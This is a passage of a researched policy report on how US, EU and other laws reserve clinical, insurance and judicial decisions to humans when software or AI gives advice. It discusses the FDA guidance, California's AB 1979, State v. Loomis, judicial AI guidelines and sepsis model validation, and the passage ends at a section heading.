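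The other main change concerns urgent decisions. In 2022, the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed the criterion on recommendations, and critics replied that the statute contains no such limit. The agency now relies mainly on the criterion on independent review, reasoning that a clinician who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. (The National Law Review noticed that the 6 January text still had a reference to urgency under the old heading. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to correct a leftover of this kind, although several of its examples still cite both criteria.)

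Covington considers the agency's overall approach to urgent software unchanged, but the move does usefully limit the new discretion. That discretion covers software that fails only because it gives a single recommendation. Urgent software also fails on independent review, so it is not covered. The FDA's example is a tool that predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency will leave such a tool alone if it predicts future risk in general, but will regulate it if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The guidance does not specify a cutoff between the two.

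### Applying the test to a sepsis alert

A sepsis model such as Epic's might not pass the rule on inputs. The FDA does not usually treat routine vital signs from separate visits as a pattern, but it does treat hourly pulse and oxygen readings as one when software analyses them for signs that a patient is getting worse. A model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes could therefore fail, depending on how often it receives new measurements.

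The FDA lists as a device any software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. A better explanation of COMPOSER's sepsis alert would not change its status as a device, because the alert is a specific diagnostic output and supports a decision that cannot wait. COMPOSER labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate", which is the kind of information about unexpected data that the FDA wants clinicians to have. But the nurse who receives the alert still has little time to study its basis.

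Removing the alarm might not exempt the software either. Even if physicians had to look up the score in the chart on their rounds, a forecast of sepsis in the next few hours would still resemble the 24-hour forecast of a heart attack, so the FDA would probably treat the software as a device.

Device status mainly affects the maker, who may have to show the FDA evidence that the product is safe and effective. Requiring that evidence is sensible when people will have to act on advice before they can check it. Device status does not prevent a hospital from using the alert or tell a physician how to respond to it. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, so it describes where the agency intends to focus its oversight, not what every maker has already done.

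### Being able to review and actually reviewing

The exemption depends on what the maker intends and what the software makes possible. The maker does not have to show that physicians read the explanation, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether their design is usable. The software could remain exempt even if a physician repeatedly accepted its recommendations without ever opening the explanation.

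Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking or to miss what it does not flag. The FDA treats it mainly as a reason to regulate software that is highly automated or supports urgent decisions. But a physician may also skip reviewing a routine recommendation because she has 20 patients. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) reports that Assembly Member Mia Bonta, who introduced a state bill on clinical AI, cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. One experiment cannot establish how often physicians skip the review in ordinary work, but it does suggest that having a clinician in the process is not enough to filter out bad advice.

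If clinicians do not review the recommendations of exempt software, neither the FDA nor a physician checks it. Gonzalez and Newberger generally favour lighter regulation of low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. They also expect the 2026 guidance to let makers disclose less detail about their algorithms than before.

The FDA has a reasonable defence, because it regulates products and cannot watch every physician at work, and because nobody can review a recommendation whose basis is hidden. More people may also read a short explanation than a long one. But someone else then has to find out whether physicians do the review, and the hospital is much better placed to do so than the maker.

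### California's duty on hospitals

Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, gives California hospitals a duty of this kind from 1 January 2027. The final text, published by the legislation tracker GovBuddy as *AB 1979* (2026), requires health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever decision support informs a patient's care. The definition of decision support covers any AI system whose output aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so it clearly includes a sepsis alert. It excludes systems for booking appointments and taking payments.

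The law also bans two uses of AI. A facility may not use AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law requires a licensed person to perform, or to direct or guide unlicensed staff in performing such a function. An alert that prompts a registered nurse to examine a patient breaks neither ban. A system that ordered antibiotics itself would break the first, and one that guided an unlicensed assistant through a nursing assessment would break the second.

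Other laws determine which functions need a licence, and this leaves some hard cases. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a clinician interpreting them. FDA authorisation is not a Californian licence, so a clinic using such a system in California would have to establish whether state law reserves reading the photographs to a professional. A state can also waive some of its rules, as Utah did to let an AI system renew prescriptions.

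The duty falls on institutions, but the enforcement provisions mostly concern professionals. A physician who violates the law comes under the Medical Board of California or its osteopathic counterpart. If a violation amounts to practising without a licence, the relevant licensing board can ask a court to stop it. The draft of 2 July also listed penalties for licensed hospitals and clinics, but the final text does not. The final text preserves the boards' and enforcement agencies' other powers, so a hospital that fails in its duty could still face action. However, the law does not specify what happens if a hospital gives its physicians no time to think but no physician has done anything wrong.

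### What California dropped

AB 1979 was much stricter in the spring. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, the 9 April version prohibited facilities from using AI for any task that replaced a licensed professional's judgment. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the 23 April version, which instead required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of decision support and that a professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output.

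The California Hospital Association objected that the bill would make a hospital legally responsible for what only the individual clinician can do or fail to do. It also complained that hospitals would have to prove that clinicians were not relying solely on tools that sort and display patient records. Epic, which makes the sepsis model, also opposed the bill.

Legislators weakened the bill in stages. The official digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that in June legislators changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise". On 2 July they deleted the rule against decisions based solely on the output, and changed the duty to ensure independent judgment into a duty to take reasonable steps. The hospital association then became neutral on the bill, according to Farouk's letter to the Senate, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026).

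The deleted rule was the most visible loss, but it might not have achieved much. A physician who glances at the chart before accepting a recommendation can say that she did not rely solely on the software. The June change probably matters more, because it replaced a duty to exercise judgment with a duty to preserve the ability to exercise it, which can be met even when the clinician doesn't use that ability. California's rule is now close to the FDA's criterion, which also concerns what a clinician is able to do. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, still describes the duty as ensuring that a provider "exercises" independent judgment, which is the wording the legislature abandoned.

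The hospitals' objection was partly right, since no manager can ensure that a physician thinks. But managers decide how many patients she has, how long an alert stays on her screen, and whether disagreeing with it takes one click or a written report. "Reasonable steps" fairly describes what an institution can do. The law does not list the steps, and nobody will know how strict the standard is until a board or a court applies it.

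A companion bill, AB 2575, would have made one of those steps explicit by prohibiting retaliation against workers for relying on decision support or declining to rely on it, according to Holland & Knight. Newsom vetoed it. He thought its standard of proof was impractical because it depended on whether an employer had acted "solely based on" the worker's choice, and that the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. A hospital that punished nurses for closing false alerts would still have trouble claiming that it had protected their independent judgment, but AB 1979 gives the nurses no specific right to complain.

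### Bias and the competence of the system

AB 1979 protects the clinician's role regardless of how well the software performs. Senate Bill 503 addresses one aspect of that performance, the risk of bias. Newsom signed it on the same day, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), developers and the facilities that use their systems must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of biased impacts. A biased impact is a worse outcome, worse care or less access to care for someone because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

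For each system with such a risk, the developer must make reasonable efforts to reduce that risk and give the hospital documents that summarise the training data, including how well the data represent different groups if that information exists. The documents must also describe how the developer evaluated the system and how the hospital should monitor it. The hospital must monitor the system regularly and take proportionate steps against the risk. A hospital that builds a model for its own use does not have to write the documents if it already has the information.

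These documents could help physicians as well as compliance officers. If a sepsis model misses more cases among patients of one ethnic group, a physician who knows this has a reason to worry less about a high score in that group and more about a low one. But SB 503 sets no limit on the difference in accuracy between groups. It also sets no minimum accuracy, so a model that is equally poor for everyone would raise no issue under the law. SB 503 has no penalties of its own, but it prevents a hospital from using compliance as a defence against a claim of unlawful discrimination.

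### Insurers' denials

States have written firmer rules for insurers. Before paying for a treatment, a health insurer often checks whether it is medically necessary, a process called utilization review. In Texas, SB 815 bars a company that carries out these reviews from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". According to the Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025), a qualified human reviewer must therefore make the decision to refuse care. The law has applied since 1 September 2025, and the state's insurance department can audit how insurers use these systems.

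An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, also prohibited systems from suggesting, recommending or assisting in a denial. The final text omits those words, so an insurer can argue that software may recommend a denial as long as a person makes it. But if the reviewer accepts nearly every recommendation, it is hard to dispute that the software at least partly made the decision. Texas has the strictest wording of the American rules described here, but it is unclear about cases where a person formally makes the decision but nearly always follows the software.

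Arizona's HB 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review individually each denial of a claim on medical grounds, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The Arizona House of Representatives confirms that the same duty covers refusals to authorise treatment in advance. The enacted section on claims does not mention AI, although the version the House first passed, Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), prohibited the use of AI to deny claims on medical grounds.

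This wording has two advantages. It applies equally to recommendations from software and from junior employees, so insurers gain nothing by arguing about what counts as AI. It also requires the director to exercise judgment, which California decided not to require of clinicians. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum review time and requires no particular record of the director's reasoning, so a signature looks the same whether the director spent twenty minutes on the file or five seconds.

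Insurance rules are easier to write because approving a claim does not harm the patient, so a state can let software approve claims and require a person to make any denial. In a hospital, both unnecessary antibiotics and a missed case of sepsis can do harm. If a rule required a physician only for positive alerts, the software alone would decide that every other patient was well.

### The European Union's duties on makers and hospitals

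The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. European device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

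Article 14 is about design. The supplier must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular case
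- stop the system

Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the supplier's instructions for using the system, make sure input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must tell its staff and their representatives before it introduces such a system at work.

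For a sepsis alert, this means a hospital would have to name the people who oversee it, train them in its typical errors, and give them the authority to switch it off. A policy stating that "the clinician remains responsible" would not be enough. The training and authority requirements go further than anything in AB 1979. But the Act does not specify whether the overseer is the nurse who sees each alert or a committee that reviews monthly figures. Overseers must be able to disregard an output in a particular case, which suggests the nurse, and to stop the system, which is clearly a job for someone more senior, so a careful hospital would appoint both. The Act does not require overseers to examine every output.

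None of these duties applies to hospitals yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety law, including medical devices. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, including court assistance and emergency patient triage. A hospital that uses software to decide which emergency patients staff see first should therefore plan for the earlier date, even if it expects its other clinical software to fall under the later one.

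| Rule | Who is bound | What is reserved to a person | What is left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | Software makers | The chance to review the basis of a recommendation, without a design that expects primary reliance on it | When a decision is "time-critical"; when only one option is "clinically appropriate" |
| California AB 1979 | Health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices | The ability to exercise independent judgment; clinical functions that require a licence | What "reasonable steps" are; the penalty for a hospital |
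| California SB 503 | Developers and the facilities that use their systems | Nothing; it concerns bias | How much bias is acceptable; minimum accuracy |
| Texas SB 815 | Companies that review claims for insurers | The decision to refuse care as unnecessary | When a recommendation "partly" makes the decision |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers and their medical directors | Individual review of each medical-necessity denial | How much review is enough |
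| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Suppliers (14) and users such as hospitals (26) | Oversight by trained people who can reject an output or stop the system | Whether someone must review each case |

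## What the law reserves to judges

The rules for hospitals mostly concern whether a clinician can review software's advice, while those for courts mostly concern how much weight a judge may give it. The court rules are usually short formulas: a score may be one factor, or it may not be the sole basis for a decision, or it may not be "determinative". The best-known formula comes from a Wisconsin case about a prison sentence.

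### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences and alleged that he drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing. The judge also received a report on Loomis with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates people from 1 to 10 on their risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

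According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the report warned that COMPAS scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor argued that they were still factors in the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools. The two consecutive sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in prison, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

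Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on the ground that the use of the score had denied him due process. He made three claims, and the court rejected all of them:

- **Accuracy.** Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check whether his score was right. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as his twelve arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong.
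- **An individual sentence.** The score describes a group of similar people, not Loomis. The court agreed that a determinative score would raise a constitutional problem, but it thought that a score considered alongside other facts gives the judge a fuller picture of the individual.
- **Gender.** COMPAS takes a person's sex into account. The court found that this makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

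The reply on accuracy is incomplete, because a defendant who confirms that he has twelve arrests still doesn't know whether the tool gives them a sensible weight.

### What Wisconsin judges may do with the score

No justice dissented, but the court attached conditions. A judge may treat a COMPAS score as a relevant factor when sending a low-risk offender to an alternative to prison, assessing whether staff can supervise an offender safely and effectively in the community, or setting the terms of probation and supervision. A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether community supervision would be safe. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

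The permitted and prohibited uses overlap. The court let judges consider a high score when they assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. When the choice is between probation and prison, a judge who decides that he cannot be has decided to imprison him. The court also let judges use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which affects who goes there, though only in the offender's favour. It may have wanted scores to affect imprisonment only in this way, but the first permission also lets a high score contribute to a prison sentence.

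Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits in writing. It should also warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
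- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin
- the makers intended the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

These warnings advise caution but don't specify how much a judge should discount a score. A judge who learns that studies "have raised questions" about minority offenders can't tell from that whether to treat a black defendant's 8 as a 7 or a 5. The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen the five warnings, because the supreme court wrote them only when it reviewed the sentence. The court upheld the sentence after concluding that the judge had given the score little or no weight.

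Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required any trial judge who considers a risk score to discuss its relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also thought the supreme court itself did not understand COMPAS. At oral argument, the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers for both sides how it worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," yet it had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

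Her proposal would require trial judges to write down why a score is relevant, which would give an appeal court more to review than a standard warning. But busy trial judges would have to evaluate a tool that the state's highest court had been unable to evaluate, and many would probably copy the same paragraph into every case. Still, having to explain a score's relevance may help a judge notice when the score is irrelevant.

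### How an appeal court could tell

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had evidence that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score. The judge gave other reasons when he sentenced Loomis. At a later hearing, he said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score.

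The lawyer's concession shows that the sentence was lawful without the score, but not that the judge would have chosen it. The maximum was seventeen and a half years, and the same facts could have supported a much shorter sentence or a longer one. The judge's statement is more relevant, but he made it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and few people can say reliably what they would have decided without information they had already seen. Loomis also had the burden of proof, because Wisconsin requires a defendant to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor.

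The judge also said that the score reinforced what he had concluded from Loomis's record. But COMPAS works largely from criminal history, so the score partly repeated facts he had already counted. This is the same double counting as with the sepsis alert and the lactate result. The overlap also makes factors that support a sentence "independently" hard to find, since the most obvious one, the defendant's record, is the main input to the score.

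Letting a score count but never settle a case also poses a logical problem. Suppose a judge grants probation unless the reasons against it add up to 10 points. The crime and the defendant's record come to 9, and a high score adds 2, so the defendant goes to prison because of the score. Even 1 point would settle this case. The only way to guarantee that the score never settles any case is to give it no weight, and then there is no reason to put it in the report.

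Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. She defined considering as observing the score and weighing it with other factors, and relying as depending on it. Her distinction bars judges from deciding on the score alone. It doesn't resolve close cases, because any factor a judge weighs will sometimes decide the outcome.

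Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thought the ruling might be hard for judges to follow. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes him as saying that, other things being equal, a high score will make someone "much less likely" to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

The best defence of requiring judges to give independent reasons is that the rule governs how they justify a sentence, not what influenced them. Appeal courts never know for certain what moved a judge, so they check whether the stated reasons are lawful and sufficient. A defendant whose crime and record fully justify six years in prison has not obviously suffered an injustice because the judge also saw a risk score. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up on limiting the score's influence. Every judge in a county could follow the score in every case and still write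 adequate reasons, and no appeal would reveal it, because detecting the pattern would require comparing many cases rather than reading one transcript.

A judge could supply better evidence of the score's effect in a single case by writing down a provisional sentence before looking at the score. If the final sentence was different, the judge would have to explain the change, and an appeal court would know how the score had affected the sentence.

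### Limits on the question and proof that the tool works

The Wisconsin court drew on *Malenchik v. State*, a 2010 decision in which the Indiana Supreme Court encouraged judges to use risk assessments. Under *Malenchik*, judges may not treat the results as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or use them to determine the total length of a sentence, but they may use them to help decide how the offender serves it. This limits which questions a judge may use a score to answer, not only how much weight the score may have. A limit on questions is easier to enforce than a limit on weight, because a transcript may well show that a judge cited a score as a reason for a longer sentence but can't show how much the score mattered. However, a score can still affect how long someone spends in prison, because deciding how an offender serves a sentence includes deciding whether to suspend part of it.

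Neither state court required proof that the tool worked for the people it was used on. Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population, and its court responded with a warning. The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, arguing that nobody had shown them to be valid for Indigenous people. By statute, the service must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The majority held that the service had breached this duty because it had known about the concern for years and kept using the tools without investigating.

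The decision was narrow. The court declared that the prison service had breached the statute but did not order it to stop using the tools. It did not find that the tools were inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. *Ewert* also concerned a prison service, not a sentencing judge. The case matters because it made the institution responsible for checking the tools' accuracy, which a prisoner could hardly do from a cell.

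In Pennington County, the PSA's scores predicted less well for Native American defendants. A duty like Canada's would require the county to act on that finding, while under Wisconsin's approach it would add a sentence to the warnings.

### When the score is the decision

If the person with the formal right to decide nearly always follows a score, it is fair to ask who is deciding. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered a version of this question in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and would not tell her how it had weighed the facts about her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. SCHUFA argued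 that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the lender would be unable to explain the score to the borrower, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with poor scores.

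The main difference from *Loomis* is the evidence. Whether lenders draw strongly on a score depends on what they usually do, which can be checked in their records. A loan officer cannot settle it by insisting that she also read the application. The court did not specify how often lenders must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Nor did it prohibit all automated decisions, because the GDPR allows them with safeguards if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

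The *SCHUFA* ruling does not bind American courts. A separate EU directive covers criminal justice data and has a similar rule on solely automated decisions, but the court did not interpret that directive in the case. If the ruling's reasoning applied in New Jersey, and judges there detained nearly everyone marked "No Release Recommended", the recommendation would legally count as the decision. The judges would keep their formal authority, but defendants could demand an explanation from whoever wrote the scoring rules.

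### Rules for judges' use of generative AI

Since 2025, courts have written many rules for judges who use language models. The rules permit some supporting tasks and require judges to make the decision themselves, but they differ on legal research, drafting and disclosure.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising long texts, preparing presentations and handling emails and memos as potentially helpful uses of AI. It advises against using AI for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently, and for legal analysis, because public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. Judges must always read the underlying documents. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, took much the same approach in 2023, when he used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. Legal Cheek quotes him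 explaining that he knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one.

In October 2026, Birss also issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers how the judiciary adopts AI tools. Legal Cheek reports that tools may not determine the outcome of a case or replace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion, and that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output. Judges may use only approved tools. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that these tools must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled.

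A steering group chaired by the lead AI judge oversees all development, piloting and deployment. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the group assesses legal, ethical, operational and security issues before a new product or use can go ahead, and that people can raise concerns with it. The group may matter more than the rule on approval, because a central body can at least arrange for a product to be tested on a thousand cases. A judge can check a summary against the documents but can't run a test of that size.

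Quebec's four levels of court signed stricter guidelines on 31 August 2026. Global News links their urgency to a March report that a Quebec decision had cited nonexistent cases. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* bars judges from using generative AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or their relevance, or formulate the reasons for a decision. Birss's use of ChatGPT would probably have broken this rule if the passage was part of his legal reasoning.

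Quebec mostly limits judges' use of AI to description. A judge may ask for a chronology of facts she has already identified, or for a summary of a witness's testimony that reports who said what and when. She may not ask which statements matter most, because deciding what is relevant or credible is part of judging. This distinction is sensible but hard to maintain, since any summary leaves something out and the software determines what. The guidelines therefore require her to check the result against the recording, transcript or original document.

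The confidentiality rules narrow the permitted uses further. Judges should not give a tool their draft judgments or their notes on a pending case, and the courts do not yet have an approved tool of their own. An optional checklist includes whether the judge formulated her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Such a record would provide much the same evidence that was missing in *Loomis*. The guidelines are strict, but they are only recommendations.

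In the Philippines, the Supreme Court's 2026 framework permits more uses of AI but has firmer controls. A law dean's column in the Daily Tribune lists legal research, summaries, translation and compiling authorities among the permitted tasks. AI output may not be the "sole, primary or determinative basis" of any adjudicatory outcome, and according to the law firm Cruz Marcelo, judges must do all legal reasoning and reach all conclusions independently. Newswav's *SC OKs regulatory framework for judiciary's use of AI* adds that nobody may use an AI tool unless the full Supreme Court has expressly authorised it. Some press accounts, including the Manila Bulletin's *SC adopts framework on AI use in judiciary* (2026), omit most of the restriction by mentioning only the ban on AI as the "sole basis" and leaving out "primary" and "determinative".

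The Philippine framework also requires users to disclose which tool they used, for what purpose and to what extent, and to state that they have preserved the output. English judges have no general duty to describe their preparatory work. This follows tradition, since judges don't usually disclose their assistants' notes either, and a party can still challenge the reasons in the judgment. But if an AI summary left out a witness who helped the losing party and the judge didn't notice, that party might never learn why the judgment didn't mention the witness. If the output were preserved, an appeal court could compare it with the judgment.

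Morocco's judicial council limits commercial AI tools to preparatory, technical and research tasks, such as searching for precedents, until its official system is ready. iAfrica reports that judges there should not treat AI as an "absolute basis" for any decision. This could mean that AI cannot be the only basis, or that judges must not accept its output without question. UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals (2025) are broader and non-binding. Their principles include human oversight, transparency and the ability to contest decisions in which AI played a part.

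Other courts limit the use of AI in judicial decisions. Canada's Federal Court will not use generative AI to decide cases or write judgments without first consulting the public, according to Mondaq. Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria* reports that the court allows supporting uses of generative AI but keeps it out of judicial decision-making.

### Whether Chinese judges must explain departures

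Chinese courts use software more widely, including systems that find similar cases and suggest sentences. A South China Morning Post report of July 2022 said that judges there had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. The national rules that the Supreme People's Court issued that December do not include this duty. Under these rules, AI may not decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Its results are only for reference, and judges and parties may choose whether to use it.

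National rules from 2020 require judges to search for similar cases in some situations, such as when the law is unclear, and software usually helps with the search. If a party relies on one of the Supreme People's Court's official guiding cases, the judge must respond to it in the reasons for the judgment, but this duty does not extend to the software's suggestions.

Local practice can demand more of judges than the law does. Some Chinese courts have used software that compares a proposed sentence with past ones and alerts the judge, and sometimes the judge's superiors, if it is unusual. A judge whose superior will see the alert has good reason to stay within the normal range, even if the output is formally only a reference. New Jersey judges, by contrast, have a legal duty to explain departures in writing.

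### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts, or if it is intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. The Act's preamble excludes AI used for purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments or helping staff to communicate.

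Most difficult cases fall between these two. A tool that summarises evidence helps a judge to research the facts, so it seems to come under the entry, although English judges may regard it as one of the safer uses. Its maker could try to rely on another exception, for systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not materially influence the outcome. That exception never covers systems that profile people, so the maker of a pretrial score could not use it. But if a European court adopted the PSA, the Act might still not apply, because a fixed table of points may be too simple to count as AI.

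High-risk status brings the same duties on design and human oversight as in medicine, but it does not limit how much weight a judge may give to an AI system's output. The preamble adds that a human must still make the final decision.

### The formulas in order of strictness

Suppose a New Jersey defendant scores 6 for risk of missing court, so the framework recommends no release. He has a job, and his sister has offered to drive him to court. Most of the formulas come from rules on sentencing or generative AI and would not bind the judge in his case, but applying them to his score shows how much they differ.

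| Formula | Where a version appears | What the judge could do with the 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One factor among several | Wisconsin, as a general description of COMPAS | Give it any weight, as long as she also considers the job and the sister |
| Not the sole basis | Press accounts of the Philippine framework | Detain him if she has at least one other reason |
| Not the primary basis | The Philippine framework | Detain him only if her other reasons together matter more than the score |
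| Not determinative | *Loomis*; the Philippine framework | Detain him only if she would have done so without the score |
| No use on the merits | Quebec, for generative AI | Leave the score out of the decision on release |

A judge can very easily satisfy the ban on using the score as the sole basis for a decision. She could cite the defendant's missed court dates as her other reason, although the score already includes them. The ban would start to constrain her if it required a reason outside the PSA's nine facts, because she would then have to find something new about him.

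A rule that a score must be "not determinative" has a clear meaning, and it is stricter than a rule that the score must be "not the primary basis" for a decision, because even a minor factor can tip a close case. Taken literally, it would let a judge use the score only to confirm a decision she had already reached. A reviewer would have trouble proving a breach of the "primary basis" rule, although it sounds much stricter, because judges don't assign percentages to their reasons. The English rule that AI must not determine the outcome or displace judicial reasoning is close to "not determinative", though it still allows a judge to use AI to summarize the evidence.

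A ban on any use is the easiest limit to check, since the court can keep the score out of the file. It makes sense for a chatbot's legal analysis, which has no known error rate for the case and which the judge would have to redo anyway, but less sense for a score that researchers have tested locally and found accurate. Without the score, judges would still have to predict whether the defendant will return to court, from much the same record and by a method nobody has tested. To impose a ban, New Jersey's legislature would also have to change the law, which tells judges to consider the assessment.

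## Testing whether a system is competent for a given task

Few of these rules require anyone to show that a system is accurate enough for its job, so the hospital or court that adopts one usually has to find out for itself. That means naming the task and the action it triggers, choosing an outcome to measure, testing the system on local data, including on subgroups, and comparing it with the people who do the task now. The institution then tests the system again when something changes. Hundreds of hospitals were using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model before any independent researchers had published a test of it.

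### The task and the outcome

"Predicting sepsis" is too vague a task to test. A hospital has to specify who will see the score, at what point in the patient's stay, and what they will do in response. An alert that sends a nurse to the bedside can be wrong fairly often, because checking on a false alarm takes only a few minutes. If the alert led straight to antibiotics, the same error rate would be much harder to defend.

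Timing matters because an alert is of little use once a physician already suspects sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of the first Epic model on 77,000 adults. The researchers measured its AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 on those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was partly picking up clinicians' suspicions from the tests and treatments they had ordered.

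No single laboratory test establishes that someone has sepsis, so researchers apply a definition to the patient's record. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared three definitions using nearly 200,000 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They ran the second Epic model without showing clinicians its scores. Sepsis was present in 2.9% of visits under Sepsis-3, the definition they had used to train the model, and in 1.2% under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of flagged visits involved sepsis under Sepsis-3 and 6.8% under the Medicare definition. Yet the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was higher for the Medicare definition (0.94 against 0.89), so a model can rank patients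 well even when most of its alerts are false.

Sepsis-3, as researchers usually compute it, counts only patients for whom someone ordered both cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 study of the second model therefore left out untreated sepsis. If the model correctly flagged such a patient, the study would have counted that as a false alarm.

A tool can fail at its task if it is built to predict a badly chosen outcome. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that used past health spending as a proxy for illness when selecting patients for extra care. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. Testing how well it predicted spending would not have revealed the problem.

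### The 2021 test of the Epic model

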